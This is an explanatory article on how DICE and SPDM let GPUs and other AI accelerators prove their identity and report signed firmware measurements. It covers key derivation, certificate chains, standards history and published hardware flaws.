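# DICE and SPDM: how AI accelerators prove their identity and report their firmware

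## What device attestation is and where DICE and SPDM come from

Device attestation lets a piece of hardware report what it is and what software it runs, in a form that another machine can check. The report is cryptographically signed, so neither the hardware's owner nor an attacker on the network can easily forge one. DICE and SPDM are two industry standards for attesting individual chips, including the GPUs and other accelerators that train and run AI models. In DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a chip derives keys from a built-in secret and from the firmware (low-level software) it starts. SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) lets another machine request proof of the chip's identity, read signed records of its firmware and set up an encrypted connection to it.

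Suppose a company wants to load a confidential AI model onto a GPU it rents in someone else's data centre. The company reaches the card only over a network and has only the provider's word that the GPU is genuine and runs firmware the manufacturer approved. An honest provider could still be wrong if an intruder had altered the firmware or nobody had installed last month's patch. A serial number can't prove the card's identity or the state of its firmware. The Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024) classes a plain number in flash memory as weak identification, because an attacker can change it or copy it to another device.

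The company needs evidence that only the real chip, running the real firmware, could have produced. It can then withhold the key to its model until it has verified that evidence. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) describes almost the same case, in which a manufacturer releases a machine-learning model, or the key to one, only to a device that has passed attestation.

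### Hashes, signatures, certificates and nonces

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a quite different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches a given hash. The hash of a firmware image is therefore a fingerprint short enough to send and compare. In attestation, such a hash is called a measurement. The term also covers a hash or plain value that records configuration or state, such as whether a debugging mode is on.

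A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder signs a message with the private key, which is kept secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. To establish whose key it is, the checker relies on a certificate, which is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given holder. Certificates form chains. A GPU manufacturer can closely guard one root key, use it to certify an intermediate key, use the intermediate key to certify further keys, and so on down to the key inside one particular GPU. The customer needs only the manufacturer's root certificate in advance and can check each signature in the chain from the chip's own certificate back to the root.

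A dishonest provider could record a healthy GPU's signed replies in January and replay them in June, when the signatures would still be valid. To prevent this, the customer sends a nonce, a large random number that nobody can guess beforehand, and the GPU signs it together with its measurements. The customer can detect an old recording because it won't contain the new nonce.

### Secure boot and measured boot

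A chip starts in stages. A small program, usually fixed in the silicon, loads a second program, which loads a third, until the full firmware is running. Secure boot and measured boot are two safeguards for this sequence. Under secure boot, each stage checks the manufacturer's signature on the next one and does not start code that lacks it. Under measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before starting it and stores the hash where later code cannot alter it. Measured boot does not block any code, but it leaves a record that someone else can use to judge what was loaded.

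Old firmware shows the difference between secure boot and measured boot. A two-year-old release with a since-discovered security hole still has a valid manufacturer's signature, so secure boot will start it unless the chip also blocks downgrades. A remote checker that sees the firmware's hash will recognise the old release. *RIoT* (England, Marochko and colleagues, 2016), the Microsoft paper from which DICE grew, describes proving that a device runs up-to-date, patched code as the most common use of attestation. Measured boot alone would record malware but still start it, so it works best together with secure boot.

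Each stage has to measure the next one before starting it, because a compromised program that measured itself could report any hash. Trust in each program therefore depends on the one before it, back to the first, which nothing measures. This first part of the chip is called the root of trust, and everyone must trust it without checking it, since all other checks start from it. According to the Trusted Computing Group, the root of trust would ideally do almost nothing beyond hashing the next program after a reset, passing on the result and starting that program. In practice, a chip may have to load microcode and start its memory controller before it can hash anything, and everything involved in those steps is then part of the root of trust. How much this includes varies by vendor, and no standard specifies it.

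The measurements also describe the code only as it was when the chip loaded it. If an attacker later exploits a bug in genuine firmware and takes over the running program in memory, the hash from start-up stays the same.

### Who makes the evidence and who judges it

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, published the RATS architecture as RFC 9334 in January 2023. It is more a vocabulary than a protocol, and most later work on attestation can be described in its terms. The attester is the device that produces evidence, here the GPU. The endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the device protects its keys and takes its measurements properly. A manufacturer's certificate for the GPU's key is one endorsement. The manufacturer usually also supplies reference values, which are the measurements expected from approved firmware. The verifier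 compares the evidence with the reference values under a policy and issues a result. The relying party, here the customer renting the GPU, uses that result to decide whether to send the model.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes for the evidence. In the passport model, the GPU obtains a result from the verifier and presents it to the relying party, here the customer. In the background-check model, the GPU gives its evidence to the customer, who forwards it to the verifier. A customer can also run the verifier itself, but must still obtain reference values and a root certificate. One organisation may hold several roles. A manufacturer that endorses the chip, supplies the reference values and runs the verification service holds nearly all of them, so the customer has to trust that manufacturer in order to trust the result.

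A rented server contains many devices, including disk controllers, network cards, GPUs and a baseboard management controller (BMC), the small computer that manages the server independently of its main processor. These parts often come from different suppliers, and each part may have its own root of trust. A clean attestation report from the GPU doesn't show whether the network card is running the expected firmware.

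### Why small chips needed something lighter than a TPM

The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium that began under another name in 1999, had already built one root of trust: the Trusted Platform Module, or TPM. This is a self-contained security processor, commonly a separate chip on the motherboard, that keeps keys and measurements out of reach of the computer's ordinary software. The measurements go into registers that software can extend but never set directly. To record a measurement *m*, the TPM replaces a register's current value *R* with

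H(*R* ‖ *m*),

the hash of the old value joined to the new measurement. One short value therefore commits to a whole sequence of measurements in their order. On request the TPM signs its registers, and a verifier checks a log of the individual measurements against them.

A TPM costs about one dollar and uses about a tenth of a watt, according to Vlasceanu (2023). That is little for a PC but can be too much for a cheap sensor, and England and colleagues started with cheap devices. They also objected that a TPM runs complex software that itself needs patches. A compromised TPM is unlikely to have a second TPM to help it recover, so it needs something simpler underneath.

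For AI accelerators, the case for DICE over a separate TPM rests on placement rather than cost, because an extra dollar matters little to the maker of a data-centre GPU. A separate TPM exchanges data with the processor over wires on the board, which an attacker with physical access can probe. DICE puts the secret, and the code that uses it, in the same silicon as the processor whose firmware it measures. Some processor vendors now build the TPM into their own chips, which removes the wires but leaves the complexity. A machine can also use both TPM and DICE. The Trusted Computing Group gives the example of a server with a TPM for the operating system's secrets and DICE for the firmware in its peripheral devices.

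DICE needs so little hardware because it reads its built-in secret only briefly, at start-up. A TPM protects its keys for as long as the machine is on, and signs with them whenever software sends a valid request. A DICE chip uses its secret to derive a new one for the next program, and a hardware lock then hides the original until the next reset. Later stages also derive a new secret for the program that follows, but they erase the secret they received. England and colleagues call this temporal protection, as opposed to the spatial protection of an isolated security processor.

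DICE also normally produces a chain of certificates containing the measurements of successive boot stages, whereas a TPM signs a few registers. By default, DICE keys depend on the firmware as well as the chip, while a TPM can keep one identity key through any number of updates.

DICE's minimal design means that, by itself, it has no random number generator and no lasting storage for other keys. Each stage is also responsible for erasing its own secrets, and one that fails to do so can leak them to the code that follows. Because this erasure is hard to guarantee in larger systems, the Trusted Computing Group has specified an optional DICE Protection Environment, which holds the secrets for the firmware but requires additional hardware or trusted firmware.

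### From RIoT to DICE

England and five colleagues at Microsoft proposed RIoT (Robust Internet-of-Things) in 2016. Its central construction, which DICE later standardised, derives a key for the next program from both the device's secret and that program's hash. England and colleagues noted that installing a patch changes the hash and therefore gives the device a new key, which a thief who stole the old one cannot compute.

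One of the six, Dennis Mattoon, became chair of the Trusted Computing Group's DICE work group. When Mattoon (2017) presented the work at a flash-memory conference in August 2017, the draft specification had reached revision 69 and was open for public review. The Trusted Computing Group (2017) announced the DICE architecture on 18 September 2017, presenting it as security for constrained Internet of Things devices, where a TPM might be impractical. The announcement did not mention AI hardware.

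Revision 78 of the hardware specification followed in March 2018. The current version is the Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine*, dated 8 August 2024, and its intended readers are still designers who lack access to a TPM. It renamed the program that runs immediately after DICE from "first mutable code" to "first measured code" (FMC), because DICE measures this program on every chip, but on some chips nobody can change it. The earlier name causes confusion in older documents. Companion specifications, including the DICE Attestation Architecture (last updated in January 2026), cover the layers above DICE.

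### SPDM from first draft to ISO standard

SPDM came from a different body, DMTF, a not-for-profit industry association that writes standards for managing computer systems, including the protocol that components inside a server use to exchange management messages. DMTF released its first SPDM draft in May 2019. According to Firmware Security's *DMTF releases Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) spec*, the aim was to align authentication and integrity checks for components across the industry, in a form that other standards bodies could refer to. In August, DMTF (2019) was already describing encrypted sessions for version 1.1. Version 1.0 was still a draft at the time, as shown by Firmware Security's *DMTF releases SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) 0.95 spec* (2019), which dates from late September.

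In the table below, the dates from version 1.2 onward come from the release history of DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification*, and the features come mainly from SNIA's conference slides, *SPDM Post-Quantum, Authorization, and Storage* (2025).

| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | after September 2019 | device authentication, signed measurements |
| 1.1 | before December 2021 | encrypted sessions, authentication in both directions |
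| 1.2 | December 2021 | installing certificates on a device, certificates that a device derives from its own device certificate, large messages in pieces |
| 1.3 | June 2023 | several keys per device, notification of events |
| 1.4 | May 2025 | post-quantum algorithms |

Post-quantum algorithms are signature and key-exchange methods meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. SPDM 1.4 supports three that the US standards agency NIST has standardised (ML-KEM, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA), but it has no hybrid mode, so the two sides cannot agree to use both an older algorithm and a post-quantum one for the same job. Older versions remain in use, and DMTF issued maintenance releases of 1.2 and 1.3 in December 2025.

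In February 2026 SPDM became an international standard, ISO/IEC 25706:2026. DMTF wrote the text, and the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology adopted it through a procedure for specifications that outside bodies have already published. ISO/IEC's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026) contains four DMTF documents. Two define the core protocol and the format for encrypted messages, and the other two define how to carry each over DMTF's management protocol. The collection covers multiple keys and notifications, which were introduced in version 1.3, so its text must come from that version or later.

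### How the two fit together

DICE works inside the chip, creating keys and the certificates that tie them to the device and its firmware. SPDM carries another machine's requests to the chip and returns the chip's signed responses. Each can be used without the other. A manufacturer can put a fixed signing key into a chip at the factory and use SPDM with that key, and the ISO/IEC standard also allows public keys without certificates. DICE was public for more than a year before the first SPDM draft existed, and a device can send its DICE certificates over any channel that reaches the verifier. For chips that use both, the Trusted Computing Group maintains a separate specification for combining DICE evidence with SPDM's own attestation, last updated in September 2025.

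## How DICE derives a device's secrets from its firmware

DICE runs once per boot, just after a reset. In its basic form, it combines two inputs into a single number, the compound device identifier (CDI). Despite its name, the CDI is a secret and must never leave the chip. The first input is the unique device secret (UDS), a random value that differs from chip to chip. The second is the measurement of the first measured code (FMC), the program that runs next. The Trusted Computing Group's hardware specification fixes the order of the steps and leaves most other details to the manufacturer.

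### One boot, from reset to hand-over

A reset starts DICE and, on a typical chip, makes the memory that holds the UDS readable. DICE first hashes the FMC, which may be a bootloader or, on a reprogrammable chip, the file that configures the chip's circuits. The manufacturer can include hardware state and configuration in this measurement if they could affect how the FMC runs.

A device with secure boot also checks the FMC's signature at this point. *DICE⋆* (Tao, Rastogi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that copies the FMC into working memory, then checks, measures and runs that same copy. If the chip measured the code and then loaded it a second time, an attacker could swap the code in between.

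DICE then derives the CDI by feeding the UDS and the measurement into a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The FMC will hold the CDI and may well have its own hash, but it can't compute the UDS from them.

Next, DICE shuts off access to the UDS until the next reset and erases any copies from memory. The manufacturer can choose how to lock the UDS, such as with memory that the chip can read only once per boot, a special instruction, or a circuit that allows access only while the processor is executing DICE's own instructions. The manufacturer can also run DICE on a separate secure coprocessor. Finally, DICE writes the CDI where only the FMC can reach it and jumps to a fixed address inside the code it measured. The FMC should use the CDI and then erase it.

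DICE doesn't need to store the CDI, because the same chip with the same FMC computes the same value at every boot. *The Lazarus Effect* (2020), a paper on recovering compromised small devices, points out that any change to the FMC gives a different CDI, and that nobody can predict the new one without the UDS. That includes the device's owner. A dishonest data centre could install altered firmware on a GPU that uses DICE, but it couldn't compute the CDI that the approved firmware would receive.

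### Two ways to combine the secret and the measurement

The Trusted Computing Group gives two constructions:

CDI = H(UDS ‖ H(FMC))

CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(FMC))

The first way to compute the CDI joins the UDS to the hash of the FMC and hashes the result. The second uses HMAC, a standard method of hashing a message together with a secret key. It runs the hash function twice and mixes in the key each time. Manufacturers can choose the method because no other device has to reproduce the CDI.

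The Trusted Computing Group considers HMAC better than a plain hash at protecting the UDS. Cryptographers measure security strength in bits, where *n* bits means an attacker needs about 2ⁿ attempts. Following NIST guidance, the Group rates HMAC's strength as equal to the length of the hash function's output, and a plain hash's strength as about half that. With a 256-bit hash function, HMAC therefore provides 256 bits of strength and a plain hash about 128.

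The halved figure comes from collisions. Finding any two inputs with the same *n*-bit hash takes only about 2^(n/2) attempts, because each new attempt can match any earlier one. Recovering the UDS is harder than finding a collision, so the plain hash isn't obviously breakable. But the specification also requires the function to preserve the full strength of the UDS. If a plain hash's strength is only half its output length, a manufacturer with a 256-bit UDS would need a 512-bit hash function to comply, while a 256-bit one would be enough with HMAC.

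### From one layer to the next

DICE measures only the first program in the boot sequence. The Trusted Computing Group's DICE Layering Architecture (July 2020) covers the rest. It calls the FMC layer 0, the program after it layer 1, and so on. Mihalcea (2024), in *DICE Protection Environment*, shows the rule as a chain:

CDIₙ₊₁ = F(CDIₙ, measurement of layer *n*+1)

F is a one-way function, such as HMAC. Layer 0 hashes layer 1, computes CDI₁ from CDI₀ and that hash, then erases CDI₀ and starts layer 1. Layer 1 does the same for layer 2.

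Suppose a chip with the device secret U has three layers: a bootloader (layer 0), the main firmware (layer 1) and an application (layer 2). Their hashes are m₀, m₁ and m₂. The manufacturer then patches the main firmware, which changes its hash from m₁ to m₁′.

| Secret | Before the patch | After the patch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | U | U | survives |
| CDI₀ | HMAC(U, m₀) | HMAC(U, m₀) | survives |
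| CDI₁ | F(CDI₀, m₁) | F(CDI₀, m₁′) | changes |
| CDI₂ | F(CDI₁, m₂) | F(CDI₁′, m₂) | changes |

CDI₂ changes even though the application is identical, because CDI₁ is one of its inputs. Each CDI therefore depends on every program that ran up to that point. A patch to the bootloader would have changed all three CDIs, while a patch to the application would have changed only CDI₂. A second chip of the same model has a different UDS, so it would share none of these secrets even with identical firmware.

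The patched firmware can't compute the old CDI₁, because layer 0 erases CDI₀ before the firmware runs and F can't be inverted to recover it. Malware that replaces layer 1 can't compute the old CDI₁ for the same reason. However, if someone reinstalls the old firmware, the chip derives the old CDI₁ again, because the derivation doesn't depend on the date or on what ran before. DICE therefore doesn't prevent downgrades, and only keeps the old firmware from obtaining the new firmware's secrets.

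All of this depends on each layer disposing of its own CDI. Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, which specifies in detail what the Trusted Computing Group leaves open, forbids a later layer from ever obtaining an earlier layer's CDI. It also forbids the earlier layer from offering a service that uses its CDI on the later one's behalf. An operating-system kernel or a hypervisor stays active and starts many programs, so it can't erase its CDI and exit. It has to guard the CDI from all of those programs for as long as they run.

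### Turning a CDI into key pairs

A layer can't prove anything to an outside party with its CDI alone, because that party would need the same secret to check the proof. So the layer derives a key pair from its CDI and shares only the public key. Key generation normally starts from random numbers, but DICE software starts it from a value derived from the CDI, so the chip regenerates the same keys at every boot and never has to store a private key.

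In the design that Tao and colleagues implemented, layer 0 makes two key pairs:

device identity key pair = KDF(CDI₀)

attestation key pair = KDF(CDI₀, FWID₁)

KDF is a key derivation function, a one-way function that turns a secret into keys. FWID₁, the firmware identifier of layer 1, is the hash of that layer's firmware. Layer 0 passes the attestation key to layer 1, which can sign with it, but does not pass on the private half of the identity key. In the example above, the patch to the main firmware would change the attestation key but not the device identity key.

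A patch to layer 0 would change both, so the manufacturer's certificate for the device identity key would no longer match. Tao and colleagues warn that reissuing certificates for devices in the field can mean recalling them. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to keep layer 0 small and avoid changing it. They can also put it in read-only memory (ROM) or one-time fuses, so the identity can't change by accident.

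Google avoids the problem by deriving the first key pair directly from the UDS, before DICE locks it. This key pair stays the same across firmware updates. DICE uses its private key to sign a certificate for the key pair derived from the first CDI, then destroys the signing key before handing over control. The drawback is that DICE itself must generate keys and sign certificates, which takes more ROM code, and bugs in ROM can't be fixed. Google suggests reserving about 8 KB of ROM for DICE, not counting the cryptographic routines.

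Under Google's profile, a layer derives a 32-byte seed from the CDI, using a fixed public salt and the label "Key Pair". The signature algorithm Ed25519 uses the seed directly as the private key, and the post-quantum algorithm ML-DSA can also take the seed as it is. For ECDSA, the seed starts a deterministic number generator that produces the key. Every layer follows the same procedure, so the public key that one layer certifies for the next matches the one the next layer derives. Google reserves these keys for signing certificates, so a layer that has to answer attestation requests needs another key.

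### Why Google uses two CDIs

A device may also need to encrypt data that only it can read later, which Google calls sealing. Attestation and sealing have conflicting requirements for a single CDI. An attestation secret should change with every patch, but if the encryption key changed too, the device couldn't read its stored data after the first patch.

Google's solution is to derive two CDIs at each layer from different sets of inputs.

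| Input | What it records | Attestation CDI | Sealing CDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | hash of the next program | yes | no |
| Configuration | security settings, such as open debug ports or the boot source | yes | no |
| Authority | the public keys allowed to sign the firmware | yes | yes |
| Mode | not configured, normal, debug or recovery | yes | yes |
| Hidden | an optional value that appears in no certificate | yes | yes |

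At the first layer the formulas are

CDI_Attest = KDF(UDS, H(code ‖ configuration ‖ authority ‖ mode ‖ hidden))

CDI_Seal = KDF(UDS, H(authority ‖ mode ‖ hidden))

and each derivation also takes its own fixed label. At later layers, the current attestation or sealing CDI takes the place of the UDS. A manufacturer can use the hidden input to cut off a previous owner, by mixing in a secret that changes when the device is sold.

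The sealing CDI stays the same when the manufacturer issues an ordinary signed patch, and it changes when the device enters debug mode. But any release signed under the same authority gets the same sealing CDI, including an old one with a known security hole. Without secure boot, the authority input is all zeros, so malware would get the same sealing CDI as the genuine firmware. This is why Google says sealing only works well alongside secure boot.

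Google describes versioned sealing keys as a way to address the problem of old signed releases. An extra hardware unit derives keys only for the current firmware version and all earlier ones. After an upgrade, the new firmware can re-encrypt the stored data under its own version's key, after which the old release can no longer read it.

Google added the second CDI to the Trusted Computing Group's design. Google doesn't present the profile as a formal standard, but Linaro, which develops open-source software for Arm processors, reported that Google was moving to require it in Android.

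### What the hardware has to guarantee

The derived secrets are secure only if the UDS stays secret, so most of the Trusted Computing Group's requirements concern the UDS. Only DICE may read it, and nothing else may use it as an identity. Each chip's UDS must be statistically unique and unrelated to any other chip's.

The length of the UDS limits the strength of everything derived from it. A chip could derive a 256-bit key from a 128-bit UDS, but the longer key would add no security, because an attacker could guess the UDS and recompute the key. The Trusted Computing Group leaves the length to current best practice. Google asks for at least 256 bits, derived from at least 512 bits of raw randomness.

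The factory process determines whether anyone outside the chip knows the UDS. The Trusted Computing Group says that normally only DICE has it, but that the manufacturer or owner may have it too. In one of Google's three schemes, the manufacturer generates the UDS outside the chip, writes it into the chip and destroys the original. In the other two, the chip combines its own randomness with randomness injected at the factory, so the injected part alone doesn't reveal the UDS. A manufacturer that kept a copy of the UDS could compute every secret the chip derives from it. A customer can't tell from the chip's signatures whether the manufacturer kept a copy.

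Debugging tools could also expose the UDS, because they can normally read a chip's memory. A reset or software that runs after DICE may switch debugging on. While it is on, any attempt to read the UDS, even by DICE, must fail or return an unrelated value such as all zeros. A chip that boots with debugging enabled therefore can't derive its usual CDI.

The specification allows a DICE to be either immutable after manufacturing or updatable only through a secure process that its manufacturer controls. The Trusted Computing Group included the updatable kind for complex systems, and gives the makers of processors and baseboard management controllers as examples of who might need it.

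### Updates that nobody measures

An updatable DICE leaves a gap in the evidence because nothing measures DICE and, under the specification, an update to it should not change the CDI. If an update installed a version that secretly copied out the UDS, a verifier could not detect this from the derivation. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that customers have to trust such updates inherently, and that the strength of the update process is central to whether they can trust the CDI.

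The server maker Oxide (2021) found an undocumented mechanism that let NXP patch the ROM of its LPC55S69, a microcontroller Oxide had chosen as the root of trust for its servers. NXP had left the mechanism open to unprivileged software, which could use it to alter supposedly trusted functions while the chip was running. Oxide says it found the flaw by chance. The flaw wasn't specific to DICE, but a verifier that treats ROM as fixed would have been wrong about this chip.

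Google's profile also allows a chip without DICE hardware to run DICE as ordinary firmware and keep the UDS in storage that the chip can lock early in the boot. Changes to that firmware, or to anything that runs before it, don't show up in the CDIs. Google accepts this for many uses but warns that security falls as more code runs before DICE.

### When a secret leaks

An attacker who copies a CDI from a chip can derive the same keys on another computer and pose as the chip. The nonce described earlier doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can sign new nonces too.

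The damage from a leaked secret depends on which secret it is. In the three-layer example, a thief with CDI₂ can pose as that particular application on that chip. A thief with CDI₀ can use the hashes of the approved firmware, which are often public, to compute the CDI₁ and CDI₂ that the chip would have if it ran that firmware, even if it is running something else. A thief with the UDS can do this for every layer and for all future firmware.

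The Trusted Computing Group recommends patching the layer that leaked its CDI, particularly if it was the FMC, because the patch re-keys that layer. But an attacker can still use the stolen CDI to pose as the chip running its old firmware, so verifiers also have to stop accepting the old release. If the FMC has changed, the device may need a new certificate.

A firmware patch can't repair a leaked UDS. *Another vulnerability in the LPC55S69 ROM* (Abbott, 2022) reported that a flaw in this NXP chip's built-in update code let an attacker run code while the UDS was still readable, and so derive the chip's keys elsewhere. NXP confirmed that the fix required a new version of the ROM, and therefore new chips. *A Gap in the TrustZone Preset Settings for the LPC55S69* (Abbott, 2023) described a second way to get the same UDS, through gaps in the chip's configuration settings, but it required a signed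 firmware image or access to the chip during manufacturing.

AMD's server processors use a comparable scheme, in which each processor has an attestation key that depends on both the chip and its firmware versions. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes how researchers used a chain of firmware flaws to extract the seed for these keys from one generation of processors, which was enough to forge reports for any firmware version. The flaws were in the firmware that protected the seed, not in the key derivation.

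The optional DICE Protection Environment keeps CDIs out of the layers' hands, so a faulty layer can't leak one. In Mihalcea's description, each layer receives only a handle, a reference that it passes back to have something derived or signed. Trusted Firmware, an open-source project for Arm chips, has built such a service, which collects the boot measurements and derives the later layers' secrets itself. The UDS still needs hardware protection.

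### DICE⋆, a verified implementation

DICE is small enough for a machine-checked proof that the code is correct. Tao and colleagues, from the University of California, Davis, and Microsoft Research, produced DICE⋆, the first verified implementation of DICE and layer 0. Their USENIX Security slides list sending sensitive data to machine-learning accelerators in the cloud as one of two motivating cases. They wrote the code in a language that lets a programmer state what each function must do and prove that it does so, then used a tool to translate it into C. DICE came to 205 lines of C and layer 0 to 5,051. Most of the work was in the code that writes certificates.

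For DICE, the proofs show that the CDI is exactly what the HMAC formula prescribes, except that the code hashes the UDS before using it as the key. They also show that the code makes no memory errors such as buffer overflows, and that it calls the routines for locking the UDS and clearing its working memory before it finishes. For layer 0, they show that the keys and certificates match their specifications and that no private key leaks into a public output. Two different certificates can never have the same encoding, so an attacker can't load malicious firmware and exploit an encoding bug to get a certificate that describes the genuine version. In both DICE and layer 0, neither the sequence of instructions nor the pattern of memory accesses depends on a secret, so attackers can't learn secrets by measuring timing.

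Tao and colleagues compared DICE⋆ with a hand-written version on a 480 MHz microcontroller.

| | Hand-written | DICE⋆ |
|---|---|---|
| DICE, boot time | 786 ms | 689 ms |
| Layer 0, boot time | 313 ms | 208 ms |
| DICE, size | 72 KB | 68 KB |
| Layer 0, size | 92 KB | 92 KB |

DICE⋆ was about 18% faster overall, but this doesn't mean that verification speeds up code. DICE⋆ signed with Ed25519 and the hand-written version with the slower P-256, because neither had a suitable implementation of the other's algorithm. Tao and colleagues attribute DICE's faster time to this difference. They attribute the gain in layer 0 to their leaner certificate code, but the two versions of layer 0 also sign with different algorithms, so the test can't separate the two causes. The test does show that verified code needn't be noticeably slower or larger.

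The proof also assumes that the hardware-specific code correctly reads the UDS, locks it and clears memory. On the test chip, that code and the bootloader came to 815 lines of unverified C and 38 of assembly, about four times as much C as in the verified DICE. The verified program calls a function to lock the UDS, but on this chip the function is empty because the unverified bootloader does the locking. The most important hardware requirement therefore depends on code outside the proof. The guarantees cover only the C source, and an ordinary compiler could in principle break them. Tao and colleagues also excluded attacks that physically disturb the chip to make it skip instructions, attacks that exploit speculative execution, and theft of secrets during manufacturing.

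Production roots of trust are much larger than DICE⋆, and most of their code has no such proof. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to search for flaws in three open-source projects, including Caliptra, a root of trust for data-centre chips. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown security-relevant bugs. The count includes missing safeguards as well as directly exploitable flaws, and a bug could be counted without a demonstrated attack on real hardware. All three projects require code that can withstand physical fault attacks. MacDonald and colleagues stress finding such bugs before release, because a flaw in ROM or in the circuit design stays in every chip already sold.

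## How DICE certificates carry identity and measurements

When a chip presents a public key, the verifier must also learn which chip holds the matching private key and which firmware can use it. DICE chips normally provide this information in X.509 certificates, the format that secure websites also use. An X.509 certificate names an issuer and a subject, contains the subject's public key and ends with the issuer's signature. Issuers can add extra fields called extensions, each starting with a registered number, and DICE puts its measurements in these extensions.

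### Each layer certifies the next

A manufacturer can certify a chip's identity key once, at the factory, but each chip's attestation key changes with every firmware patch, so the chip has to issue that key's certificate itself. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Certificate Profiles* (2020) calls a layer that signs certificates an embedded certificate authority. Such a layer may certify only keys on its own device.

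The chip in the earlier example has a bootloader (layer 0), main firmware (layer 1) and an application (layer 2). The manufacturer has certified the device identity key, which only the bootloader can use. At each boot, the bootloader derives the attestation key and uses the identity key to sign a certificate that contains the attestation public key and the hash of the main firmware. It then passes the attestation private key to the main firmware. If the application needs its own key, the main firmware can certify it in the same way.

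The verifier checks the signatures from the manufacturer's root certificate down to the attestation certificate and reads the firmware hash there. It then checks that the attestation key signed the nonce it sent. If every layer worked correctly, only firmware with that hash, running on that chip, could have signed the nonce.

The verifier has to decide whether to trust each layer before relying on anything that layer signed. In this design, the manufacturer's certificate implicitly covers the bootloader, because an altered bootloader would have a different identity key.

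Software builds the chain by matching the issuer name in each certificate, byte for byte, with the subject name in the one above. The names may include a serial number or a firmware hash, but the Trusted Computing Group advises verifiers not to take measurements from these names.

Many chips have no trusted clock, so they can't set a sensible expiry date for their certificates. By convention, they use the last second of the year 9999, which means the certificate never expires. A chip makes new certificates either at every boot or only when its firmware changes. In both cases, an old certificate stays formally valid after a firmware update.

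### Identity from the manufacturer and from the owner

The IEEE standard 802.1AR defines two kinds of device identity, and DICE uses both. The manufacturer certifies the initial device identifier (IDevID), which can show that a particular company made the chip. The owner or another local issuer certifies the local device identifier (LDevID), which can show that the chip belongs to a particular owner's fleet. Neither identifier has to show what the chip is running now, because the attestation key is used for that.

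| Key | Who certifies it | When it becomes tied to the chip | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDevID | manufacturer | during manufacturing | proving the chip's origin |
| LDevID | owner or other local issuer | normally after manufacturing | proving membership of a fleet |
| Attestation key | usually the previous layer on the chip | at boot, if the chip derives it from the CDI | signing measurements |

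The manufacturer or local issuer can certify an identity key directly, or it can certify an embedded certificate authority that then certifies the key. The IDevID's private key must be in a layer that nobody can change, or that only the certificate's issuer can change.

Besides keeping an inventory, an owner may want an LDevID as protection in case someone else has the chip's UDS. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs, gives the example of Caliptra, whose LDevID key depends on both the UDS and "field entropy", extra randomness that the owner can program into the chip's fuses on delivery. A thief who extracted the UDS in the supply chain, or a manufacturer that kept a copy of it (the risk described earlier), would still lack the field entropy. The owner still has to be sure that the chip it is enrolling is genuine, and the obvious check is the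 manufacturer's certificate.

Each certificate lists by number the purposes its key may serve, and one key can serve several. An IDevID certificate, for instance, may also authorise its key to certify other keys or to sign evidence. Signing reference values is a separate purpose. The profiles require the manufacturer or a local issuer to certify keys for this purpose and do not provide for an embedded authority to do so, presumably because a chip could otherwise approve its own firmware.

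The 2020 profiles put these purpose numbers in a certificate's policy field. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Certificate Profiles* (2026), a public-review draft of version 1.2 from July, moves them to the extended key usage field. A verifier that checks only one of these fields will miss the numbers in some certificates. The draft also clarifies that the older term "alias certificate" means the last certificate in a chain that an embedded authority issued.

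### The DiceTcbInfo extension

The main extension for measurements is DiceTcbInfo. TCB stands for trusted computing base, the parts of a device on which its security depends. The issuing layer uses the extension to describe the environment that holds the certified key. The table follows the current public text, the Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026). This is a public-review draft of version 1.3, dated 23 July, and it warns readers not to design products from it yet.

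| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| vendor, model | who created the measurement, and the product name that goes with it |
| layer, index | the DICE layer, and a number to tell apart several instances of the same component |
| type | a machine-readable description of the measurement |
| version | the firmware's revision, as text |
| svn | the security version number, an integer |
| fwids | one or more firmware identifiers, each a hash with the name of its algorithm |
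| flags, flagsMask | operating modes such as debug, and which of them the verifier should read |
| vendorInfo | further state in the vendor's own format |
| integrityRegisters | named groups of hashes |

Version 1.1 of the Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2024) also includes most of this, including the flags mask, but not the integrity registers, which are in the 1.3 draft. A register can record a series of boot events, an accumulation of updates made while the device runs, or a set of related files. Its name lets a verifier match it with the right reference value even if the order differs.

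The security version number helps a verifier reject the old but genuine firmware described earlier. A revision such as "28.39" is of little use to a verifier without the vendor's release history. Vendors normally raise the security version number when they fix a serious flaw. As long as they do, a verifier can require a minimum, such as 7, without listing every acceptable release.

A verifier learns which bytes went into a firmware hash from information supplied with the reference values, because the hash doesn't show this. It can look up the reference values by the hash or by a combination of vendor, model, type and version. A certificate can also contain the reference values or a link to them. If it contains the values, the manufacturer has to know the approved measurements when it issues the certificate, so it can't include measurements for firmware it hasn't written yet.

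A layer may need more than one measurement, for example when it combines code from two suppliers or when fuse settings affect how it works. A related extension holds a list of DiceTcbInfo structures for such cases.

Every field of DiceTcbInfo is optional, and so is the whole extension, as long as the verifier gets the same information some other way. So two chips can both comply with the standard while one reports much less than the other.

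### Whatever feeds the CDI must be in the evidence

A DICE key depends on the firmware, but a verifier that sees a new key can't tell from it what changed. The certificate gives the key's inputs in readable form. The Trusted Computing Group requires everything that contributed to the CDI to appear in the evidence, and if either the CDI or the evidence changes, the other must change too. The only exception is for values that physically can't be changed on the device.

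If a fuse setting feeds the CDI but doesn't appear in the certificate, changing the fuse gives the chip a new key with the same description as before. The verifier can't tell that the setting has changed.

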